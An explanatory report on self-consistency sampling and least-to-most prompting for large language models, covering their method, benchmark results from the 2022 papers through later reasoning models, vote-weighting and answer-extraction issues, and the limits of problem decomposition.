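# Self-consistency sampling and least-to-most prompting: accuracy, reliability and compute cost

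## What are self-consistency and least-to-most prompting meant to fix?

Self-consistency and least-to-most prompting are techniques for getting more accurate answers from a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, without retraining it. With self-consistency, a user asks the model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. With least-to-most prompting, the model splits a hard question into easier ones and answers those in order. Researchers at Google published both in spring 2022, when even the largest models got many school arithmetic problems wrong.

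### Why one question can get several answers

A language model works on tokens, each roughly a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes several rules for picking the token. The rule determines whether the same question always gets the same answer.

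Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt yields one fixed output. That output may not be the most probable text overall, because choosing a token rules out every text that continues from a different one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, even though the best text starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

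Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. If the model gives token i a raw score u_i, then at temperature T the probability of that token is exp(u_i / T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, since at high temperatures an occasional unlikely choice can make the text incoherent.

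Each token depends on the ones before it, so sampling one unlikely token can change the rest of an answer. The same model may therefore answer the same question with "9" on one run and "13" on the next.

### Writing out the steps

Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question, so the model can imitate them without any training. Before 2022, the examples usually paired a question with only its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning steps leading to each answer.

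One illustration of chain-of-thought prompting starts with a worked example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model must then work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the worked example gives only the answer, 11, the model answers 27. When the example also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

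A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning path is one sampled chain together with its answer. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought examples more than doubled accuracy on a set of school word problems for the largest models they tested. Models well below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains. Users later found that the examples were often unnecessary and that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could be enough.

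Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps help. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots equal in length to the equation it needed before answering. In another, it gave its answer before its reasoning. Both did about as well as giving no reasoning. The answer therefore depended on the content of the steps before it, and neither extra computing time alone nor a general reminder of relevant facts explained the improvement. This dependence is a problem when a step is wrong, because the model builds on the error.

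### Two weaknesses and two methods

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong by chance. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) observed that models which generate text token by token had no way to correct their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the same point about longer problems, where one logical error can derail a much larger solution.

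Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which Google's LaMDA model reached a wrong answer. They judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from a minor fault such as a calculator error or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. An arithmetic slip may not recur on a second attempt, but a misreading of the question very well might. A sample of 50 chains from one long-outdated model cannot establish the proportions for other models, but both kinds of error matter for the rest of this report.

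Greedy decoding does not protect against mistakes in a reasoning chain, because it repeats any mistake on every run. Sampling a single chain instead only makes the result vary between runs.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, March 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several reasoning paths for one question and returns the most common final answer. This is usually called a majority vote, even when the winning answer has less than half the votes. The hypothesis is that correct paths, however different, should lead to the same answer more often than faulty paths, which should produce many different answers. In the first tests, self-consistency raised a model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems by as much as 23.9 percentage points.

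The other weakness appears when a problem is longer than the examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". Longer lists require more steps but no new skill. With chain-of-thought prompting and examples of two and three words, a version of GPT-3 solved 84.2% of four-word lists but only 31.8% of twelve-word lists.

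Least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2022, has the model list simpler sub-questions that lead up to the original one. The model then answers them in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. On the letter task, accuracy fell far less with this method as the lists grew. The name comes from educational psychology, where it describes a graded sequence of prompts that helps a student learn a skill.

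Self-consistency is meant to fix occasional mistakes on problems the model can already solve, while least-to-most prompting is meant for problems that are too long for the model to solve whole. The two can be combined by sampling several answers to each sub-question and taking a vote. Both methods came out of the Brain Team at Google Research, and six people co-wrote both papers and the chain-of-thought paper.

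### Models that write long chains unprompted

Those diagnoses concern the models of 2022, which reasoned step by step only when a prompt led them to. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI made the approach widely known in September 2024 with o1, described in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model produced 16 outputs for each training question, and simple rules checked whether each final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Training then made outputs that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. DeepSeek supplied no human-written reasoning to copy and did not reward length, yet the model's chains of reasoning grew steadily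 longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include passages where it rechecked a step or tried a different approach. The model's score on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A model that goes back and fixes an earlier step in its reasoning has some of the self-correction that Cobbe and colleagues found missing. If it also breaks a problem into parts without being told to, it already does part of what least-to-most prompting is meant to make it do.

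The testing company Vals AI ran several models with their trained reasoning switched on and off. On its *AIME* leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.4% with trained reasoning on, using about 17,700 tokens per test, and 76.9% with it off, using about 1,300. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.3% with it on and 38.5% with it off. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between short reasoning produced on request and long reasoning learned in training. That distinction was less clear for a September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote about 17,000 tokens per test in either mode and whose scores differed by less than two points.

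### The tests that recur

Four benchmarks, or standard question sets, supply much of the evidence on both methods.

GSM8K has about 8,500 school math word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each has a numerical answer that takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to reach. Cobbe and colleagues, who made the dataset, thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem.

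MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, harder than those in GSM8K, with final answers that a program can check. Lightman and colleagues created it when they moved 4,500 test problems from a larger collection, MATH, into their training data and kept the remaining 500 for testing.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question test for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. The median entrant typically gets four to six questions right.

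GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a set of 448. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond includes only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the full set, experts scored 65%, and non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access.

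The strongest models score close to the maximum on the two harder benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond. Vals AI no longer runs AIME on new models, after a top score of 98.1% in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. A method can add little to scores this high, so most of the large gains on record come from older or smaller models.

Scores on small question sets are also noisy. One question on a 30-question AIME set is worth more than three percentage points, so Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's questions and averaged the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It measured 55%, give or take 3 points, for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings and noted that testers often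 do not report the prompt and temperature they used. A gain of two or three points from voting, measured once on a set this small, is weak evidence that voting improves accuracy.

### Three things that "reliable" can mean

By a more reliable model, someone may mean one with higher average accuracy, which gives more right answers over a large batch of questions. Benchmarks usually measure this as single-sample accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it answers each one once. Average accuracy is a suitable goal for a company that sorts ten thousand documents and can tolerate some errors.

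An engineer who needs the safe load for one beam needs to know how likely the model is to get that question wrong, and a good average over other questions is little help. A user may also want a warning when an answer is doubtful, so that a person can check it. A model that was wrong fairly often but reliably flagged its wrong answers would be more useful to the engineer than a more accurate model that never flagged them.

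Two models can have the same single-sample accuracy but differ in how consistently they answer, which affects how much they gain from self-consistency sampling. For example, models A and B might both have a single-sample accuracy of 70% on the same ten questions. Model A gets seven questions right on every attempt and gives the same wrong answer to each of the other three every time. Model B has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and its wrong answers vary. Taking the most common of 20 answers to each question still gives A seven correct answers, but gives B very nearly all ten. B's occasional wrong answers also show up as disagreement between samples, whereas A's samples agree perfectly even on the three questions it gets wrong.

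Real models have some of both. GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest AIME problems of 2025, but Epoch AI found that it had solved each one at least once in four tries. Epoch AI concluded that the model, like model B, lacked reliability rather than capability, though the sample was only four problems. In the same analysis, the public version of Google's Deep Think tried two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad ten times each and never solved either, so no vote among those samples could have produced a right answer.

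A single chain of thought gives little indication of whether it is wrong, because wrong chains can read as smoothly as right ones. Even a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. Among 50 correct answers from LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found two that the model had reached by coincidence through faulty steps. Repeated sampling offers another possible signal of reliability, the agreement rate, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Wang and colleagues compared this agreement to the confidence people gain when several ways of thinking lead to the same conclusion. The comparison is limited because the samples all come from one model, and a mistake built into that model can appear in every one of them.

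## How does self-consistency work, and what did its first tests show?

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues set it out, comes to four steps:

1. Write a prompt that contains worked chain-of-thought examples, followed by the question.
2. Sample m outputs from the model independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and set the reasoning aside.
4. Count how many outputs give each answer and return the most common one.

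Ties need a rule. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, kept whichever tied answer came up first.

One question in the 2022 tests describes a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, failing to subtract the last 15 miles. In one sampled path, it computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, again getting 25. If five samples gave 25, 40, 25, 35 and 25, the vote would return 25. Wang and colleagues printed only two sampled paths for this question, both correct, so the example doesn't show how often voting corrects a greedy error.

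### Why the vote adds up reasoning paths

Write a_i for the final answer in the i-th output. Self-consistency returns

argmax over a of Σ 1(a_i = a), with the sum running from i = 1 to m.

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 when output i gives answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for a. "Argmax" means the answer with the most votes.

The reasoning does not appear in the vote formula because the vote sums over it. A model can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, and the total probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of every chain that ends there: P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question), summed over all chains r. Statisticians call this marginalising out r. The share of samples that give an answer estimates that total.

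The answer with the highest total probability across chains can differ from the answer given by the single most probable chain. Suppose one chain leading to 40 has probability 0.25, and four chains leading to 25, the correct answer, have probability 0.15 each. The most probable chain gives 40, but 25 has a total probability of 0.60. In practice a chain runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens and any exact wording is very improbable, so two samples seldom match word for word, though their answers can still match.

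### The results of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested three Google models, UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002. Every arithmetic prompt contained the same eight worked examples, which Wei and colleagues had written for their own tests. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, repeated this ten times and averaged the scores. They compared the average with the score from one greedy chain per question, using the same prompt. Self-consistency raised every model's score on GSM8K, the school word problems.

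| Model | Greedy chain | Vote of 40 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 | 3% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 | 10% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 | 13% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 | 45% |

The scores varied by no more than half a point between runs, so lucky sampling does not explain the gains. The models that were already strongest gained the most. Self-consistency eliminated more than two fifths of the errors made by PaLM and code-davinci-002, but very few of those made by UL2.

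The letter-joining task shows the limit more starkly. The prompt had examples with two words and the test had four. UL2 scored 0% with greedy decoding and 0% with voting, and LaMDA scored 8.2% both ways. A vote can return only an answer that turns up in the samples, and that answer must also beat every wrong one. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads-up after four flips, UL2 went from 50.4% to 50.5%, about what guessing would give. (A later section takes up the theory of when voting helps and when it hurts.)

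Gains were usually smaller outside arithmetic. PaLM improved by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and by 6.3 points on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts. On a few language tasks, chain-of-thought prompting had lowered accuracy, but voting raised it above the level reached without reasoning. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% without reasoning, 81.0% with a single chain and 88.4% with a vote.

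These figures are now out of date. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured that Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, gets about 93% of GSM8K right with one greedy answer per question. PaLM, with more than sixty times as many parameters, scored well below that with a majority vote over 40 sampled answers.

### Is it the voting, or just the extra computing?

Voting over 40 sampled chains takes roughly forty times as much generation as one chain, so a single greedy chain is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried other ways to use the extra computation.

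Sample-and-rank draws as many outputs as self-consistency but keeps only the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. On code-davinci-001, it beat a single chain, though by much less than voting did. Its samples were just as varied as those in self-consistency, but it does not count how many of them reach each answer, so variety alone does not produce the full gain from voting.

Beam search keeps and extends several of the most probable partial texts at each step, but it tends to produce near-copies of one text. With UL2 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the top text from a ten-beam search scored 16.1%. A vote among all ten texts scored 21.2%, and a vote among ten ordinary samples, which were more varied, scored 25.3%. On a second arithmetic set, the three methods scored within about a point of each other, a difference small enough to be noise, so the evidence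 from beam search rests largely on one weak model and one benchmark.

A third alternative changes the prompt and decodes greedily each time. Shuffling the eight examples into 40 different orders and voting on the results raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 59.6%, and voting across 40 different sets of examples gave 58.9%. Forty samples from one fixed prompt gave 74.4%. This comparison is the most informative because every method used 40 votes. Combining sampling with each kind of prompt variation added little or nothing, with scores of 75.4% and 73.8%.

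Wang and colleagues also replaced the sentences in the worked examples with bare equations. Voting then raised LaMDA's score only from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attributed the small gain to the shorter chains, which leave less room for variety. The drop in LaMDA's accuracy before voting, from 17.1% to 5.0%, is at least as plausible a cause, since voting helped weak models little anyway.

A single sampled chain is usually less accurate than the greedy one, because sampling sometimes picks a poor token. UL2 scored 23.6% on AQuA with greedy decoding but 19.7% with one sample, and Chen and colleagues later found that accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.7% to 82.9% for PaLM 2-L, a newer Google model. The first few votes have to make up for this loss before self-consistency improves on greedy decoding.

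### Should some votes count for more?

Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the probability PaLM assigned to its chain of reasoning did not improve accuracy on GSM8K. Counting all votes equally gave 74.4%, compared with 74.1% when votes were weighted by probability normalised for length and 59.9% when they were weighted by the full probability of the text.

Those two weighted scores differ because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If two chains of 100 tokens have geometric average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the full probability of the first is more than nine times that of the second, so a handful of chains can decide the vote. Length normalisation uses the averages, 0.90 and 0.88, which hardly differ. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM's normalised probabilities were close together for right and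 wrong chains, so the weighted vote was nearly the same as an unweighted one.

They also scored each answer by the average weight of its chains, regardless of how many there were, so an answer that appeared once could beat one that appeared thirty times. Accuracy fell to 22.1% with normalised weights.

Later work found that weighting votes by the model's confidence helps only slightly. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) used a tuned rescaling to enlarge the small differences in confidence between chains before counting votes. Across nine models and four datasets, weighting by length-normalised probability then improved accuracy by about 1% in relative terms, with five or ten samples. Asking the model whether each of its answers was correct, and weighting by the probability of "yes", did slightly better.

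Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark with eight samples per question. Weighting the votes did not beat plain counting by a statistically significant margin in any of them, and the two methods chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This is compatible with Taubenfeld and colleagues' result because Althoubi's benchmarks had only 83 to 500 problems each, too few to detect a gain of 1%. Taubenfeld and colleagues used thousands of questions from most of their benchmarks.

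Discarding low-confidence chains has less predictable results than weighting them. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that weighting 512 reasoning-model samples by average confidence changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On one mathematics competition, keeping only the 10% of samples with the highest confidence near the end of the chain raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Plain counting is a sensible default for anyone who has not tested a weighting scheme on their own model and task.

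### Agreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues found that agreement rate and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K. The model was more often right on questions where more of its samples agreed. They proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which would give the model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

The finding is useful because calculating the agreement rate requires no additional samples. But it is narrow, since GSM8K answers are numbers and independent errors tend to produce different values. A correlation over a whole benchmark also does not show how often a unanimous answer is wrong. Researchers have since tested this directly on harder questions and newer models, and a later section covers their results.

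### What the vote leaves out

Wang and colleagues listed the extra computation as a limitation and suggested starting with 5 or 10 paths, since accuracy usually levelled off quickly. UL2's scores on AQuA fit that advice, rising from 19.7% with one sample to 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty, though scores from the smaller votes varied by about two points between runs.

They also warned that models sometimes wrote false or nonsensical reasoning before reaching a right answer. When asked in which month Florida has the most sunlight energy available, PaLM chose June, the correct option, in two sampled paths. In one it wrote that the Earth is closest to the Sun on 21 June, and in the other that Florida is closer to the Sun in June. The Earth is actually closest to the Sun in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. Both paths would still count as full votes,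 because only the final answer is counted. The vote therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning behind the winning answer is sound.

Self-consistency, as Wang and colleagues defined it, only works for questions whose answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or option letters, because software must be able to tell when two answers match.

### Getting the answer out of the text

Even numerical answers take some care to match. Wang and colleagues had the model end each chain with the words "The answer is" and took the first number after them. A chain that ends without an answer can't be counted. LaMDA's greedy output on one AQuA problem, about choosing 2 oranges from 10, stopped after two sentences without naming an option.

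Verma showed how much the extraction rule can affect measured accuracy by scoring the same Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K in three ways. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equation, gave 54.59% because it often picked up an intermediate result.

Verma scored single answers, but voting depends on extraction both to count the votes and to grade the winner. If software treats "18", "$18" and "18.0" as three answers, a correct majority can split and lose. Number formats also vary by language, and *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) criticises a public scoring script that treats a full stop as the decimal point, which is wrong for German and French. Multiple-choice tests have extraction problems too. Before Althoubi removed answers that matched no option, one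 model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options.

### Voting on free text and code

Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so counting identical answers rarely produces a majority. Chen and colleagues, a Google team that included two of the original method's developers, had the model compare the responses instead. Their method, universal self-consistency, numbers all the sampled responses and puts them into one prompt, which ends with an instruction to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model replies with the number of its choice.

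With eight samples, this method scored almost as well as ordinary voting on tasks where both could be used. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% with ordinary voting, and 37.4% against 37.9% on the harder MATH problems. Ordinary voting does not apply to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On that test, the method raised the share of answers rated truthful to 67.7%, from 62.1% with greedy decoding. The rater was a language model with a reported accuracy of 90–95% at predicting human judgements.

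However, the model can miscount votes. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from 8 responses to 16, and they suspected that the model counted poorly and had trouble with long prompts. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) likewise found that the method often performed worse as candidates were added. The method also returns a choice without an agreement rate, so users lose the warning that low agreement gives in ordinary voting.

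The wording of the instruction also matters. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, scores on government reports rose by a further two points on a measure of word overlap with an expert's summary.

Another approach groups responses by meaning and counts the responses in each group. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treated two answers as the same if each implies the other in the context of the question. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Grouping the first two gives Paris a probability of 0.9. The paper used these groups to measure a model's uncertainty, but they can also serve as votes for choosing an answer. A smaller language model compared the answers, which were short and factual, and matched the researchers' labels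 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. Longer answers are harder to group, because it can be unclear whether, for example, two diagnoses that differ only in a recommended dose mean the same thing.

Ontalvilla and colleagues compared responses by degree of similarity rather than with yes-or-no judgements. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, then returned the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster. Compared with picking a response at random, the method gained up to 17 points on mathematics and 4 on code, but only about one on a summary score. Similar texts can still disagree on the one detail that matters, so the user has to trust the embedding to separate them.

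Programs allow a firmer test because they can be run. The usual method runs every candidate on the same inputs, groups those with identical outputs and picks one from the largest group. According to *Semantic Voting* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaCode grouped as many as a million candidates this way. The paper's own method has a language model write the inputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) reports significant gains from such agreement alone, with generated inputs and no known correct outputs.

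Voting on program outputs still requires a rule for when two outputs match. In Chen and colleagues' tests on data-science code, exact matching gave 29.8% accuracy and a looser rule gave 30.3%. The choice of inputs can matter more. Two sorting programs that differ only on an empty list will be counted as giving the same answer if the test inputs don't include one.

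## How does least-to-most prompting work, and what did its first tests show?

Zhou and colleagues carried out least-to-most prompting in two stages, using worked examples in the prompt and no training:

1. Decomposition. The prompt contains examples of how to split a problem into simpler sub-questions, followed by the new problem. The model replies with a list of sub-questions.
2. Solving. The prompt contains examples of how to answer sub-questions, then the sub-questions the model has answered so far, with its answers, and then the next one. Software adds each new answer to the prompt for the following sub-question.

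The original problem comes last on the list, so the final answer is also the answer to the whole problem. The order matters because later sub-questions usually depend on earlier ones.

### The letter task, step by step

The letter-joining task is the simplest illustration. The prompts work through it on the list "think, machine, learning". In the first stage, the model turns this into three lists, each one word longer than the last: "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning". The second stage begins with the two-word list:

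- For "think, machine", the model writes that the last letters are "k" and "e", which make "ke".
- For "think, machine, learning", the prompt already contains the previous answer. The model writes that "think, machine" outputs "ke" and that the last letter of "learning" is "g", so the result is "keg".

A fourth word would take one more call to the model, which would add one letter to "keg". The two examples demonstrate a starting case and a rule for extending any answer by one word, which is the same for the twelfth word as for the third.

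The chain-of-thought prompt in this test used the same two lists, but its second example doesn't build on the first. It lists "k", "e" and "g" and joins all three at once. A model that follows this pattern on a twelve-word list has to join twelve letters in one step, although the examples never show more than three. Zhou and colleagues printed five chain-of-thought failures, and in all of them the model found every letter correctly but joined them wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it found "n", "e", "s" and "n" but wrote "ness", a common English word ending, instead of "nesn".

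They tested 500 random lists of each length on code-davinci-002, the stronger of the two GPT-3 versions that Wang and colleagues had used for voting. The table gives the percentage of lists the model got right.

| Prompt | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2 examples | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain of thought, 8 examples | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
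| Least-to-most, 2 examples | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |

The middle row suggests that prompt length alone does not explain the gain. Length was a possible explanation because a least-to-most prompt contains extra text that shows the decomposition. But the chain-of-thought prompt with eight examples had 573 tokens, compared with 123 for least-to-most, and still scored barely half as well on twelve-word lists.

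Least-to-most prompting still failed on about a quarter of the longest lists. In a sample of 20 failures, 19 involved an error in joining letters, usually a dropped letter. Since each answer builds on the one before, a dropped letter also makes every later answer wrong (a later section covers how such errors accumulate). With four examples, the older code-davinci-001 solved only 19.6% of four-word lists and 0.1% of twelve-word lists, so splitting the task helped little when the model could not carry out the steps reliably.

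### Longer commands

In the SCAN benchmark, a model must translate commands in a small artificial language into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its "length split", the test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training data. Code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of these commands correctly with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. The weaker code-davinci-001 scored 60.7% with least-to-most prompting and 0% with chain of thought.

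The decomposition prompt had eight examples, one of which splits "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The solving prompt had 14 examples of commands with their actions. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 examples but did not split the test command, so the difference in scores comes from the decomposition stage. Specialised systems for SCAN had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

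However, SCAN suits the method unusually well. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command, and the same few rules split every command. The model had to apply a known procedure to longer inputs, which is much easier than working out a procedure for an unfamiliar problem.

### Questions about a passage

DROP is a reading test that asks questions about short passages, many of which require counting or arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues used the questions with numerical answers and scored football reports separately from other passages. Least-to-most prompting scored 73.42% on football and 82.45% on the rest, compared with 59.56% and 74.77% for chain of thought. Prompting with examples that contained no reasoning scored 62.73% on football, which was also higher than chain of thought.

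In one DROP question, the model had to work out how many more Mormons than Muslims a passage listed. With chain-of-thought prompting, it used the number of Jewish adherents, 25,000, instead of the number of Muslims and answered 68,000. With least-to-most prompting, it looked up each figure separately, found 93,000 and 12,000, and subtracted to get 81,000. Zhou and colleagues thought the gain was large because most DROP questions can be split into simpler ones in an obvious way. To compare two numbers, for instance, the model first has to find each one.

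Some of the gain may have come from the longer prompt. Both methods had three examples of how to solve a problem, but least-to-most also had five or six examples of how to break one down. Unlike the letter task, the DROP test had no check on the effect of prompt length.

### School arithmetic, where the gain nearly disappears

On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 62.39% with least-to-most prompting and 60.87% with chain of thought. The test used a simplified version of least-to-most prompting, with one combined prompt and one example. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same example without the list of sub-questions. In the least-to-most test, the model listed its sub-questions and answered them in a single pass, and a short second request extracted the final number. This is closer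 to a chain of thought that begins with a plan than to the full method's two separate stages.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% | −2.15 |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% | +1.62 |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% | +0.34 |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% | +6.16 |
| All problems | 60.87% | 62.39% | +1.52 |

Least-to-most prompting helped most on problems much longer than the two-step example and did slightly worse on two-step problems, where a plan adds little. This roughly fits the method's purpose. But the overall gain was about 20 problems, few enough to be chance, and the gain on long problems was measured on only part of the test set.

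The combined prompt does not seem to explain the small gain. Zhou and colleagues suggested that separate prompts might do better and tested them in an appendix. They used seven examples of decomposition and four of solving, all from GSM8K's training problems. Accuracy rose to 68.01%, but chain of thought with the same four solved problems reached 68.61%. They noted that most test problems now needed no more steps than the examples did, so few were long enough for the method to help.

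A correction to that appendix shows how much a small error in a prompt can affect such comparisons. In an earlier version, one of the four chain-of-thought examples left out its last step and gave $17 as the answer instead of $3. With the faulty example, chain of thought scored 62.77%, which would have put least-to-most about five points ahead, but fixing that one line removed the lead.

Voting had raised the same model's GSM8K accuracy far more, by nearly 18 points, but it used much more compute. Most GSM8K problems are fairly short, so a model is more likely to fail because of an occasional slip, which voting can correct, than because a problem is too long.

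### Finding the split is the hard part

Zhou and colleagues found that when a person supplied the decomposition, the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed. This did not surprise them, because splitting a mathematics problem into parts one can solve essentially solves it.

In one problem from the paper's prompts, Kody was half as old as Mohamed four years ago, Mohamed is now twice 30 years old, and the question is how old Kody is now. The sub-questions are how old Mohamed is, how old he was four years ago and how old Kody was then. Each takes one small calculation, giving 60, 56 and 28, so Kody is now 32. The hard part is seeing that the solution has to go back four years and then forward again, and the list of sub-questions already shows this.

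The result suggests that the model could do the individual steps. But a person who writes the sub-questions knows how the solution goes and can try again if the first list fails. The result therefore does not show how often the model would succeed with a list written by someone who did not know the solution. Zhou and colleagues also did not report how many problems they tested this way.

The model had less trouble with decomposition when the split was obvious. On the letter task, it produced the right sequence of lists every time. Zhou and colleagues also examined 20 failures on DROP. Four came from a bad decomposition, including one "sub-question" that just reworded the original. Thirteen came from a wrong answer to a sub-question, and three from errors in the benchmark's own answers.

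Decomposition prompts also transfer poorly between subjects. Examples of how to split arithmetic problems did not teach the model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when he lived with when laptops appeared. Zhou and colleagues wrote separate decomposition prompts for the football and non-football passages in DROP. Someone therefore has to understand each kind of problem well enough to write the examples, and the accuracy figures don't include this work. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a follow-up, dynamic least-to-most prompting, which reduces this work for one family of tasks, translating sentences into a formal language. The model first analyses the grammar of the sentence, and the prompt then uses examples that match the sentence's parts.

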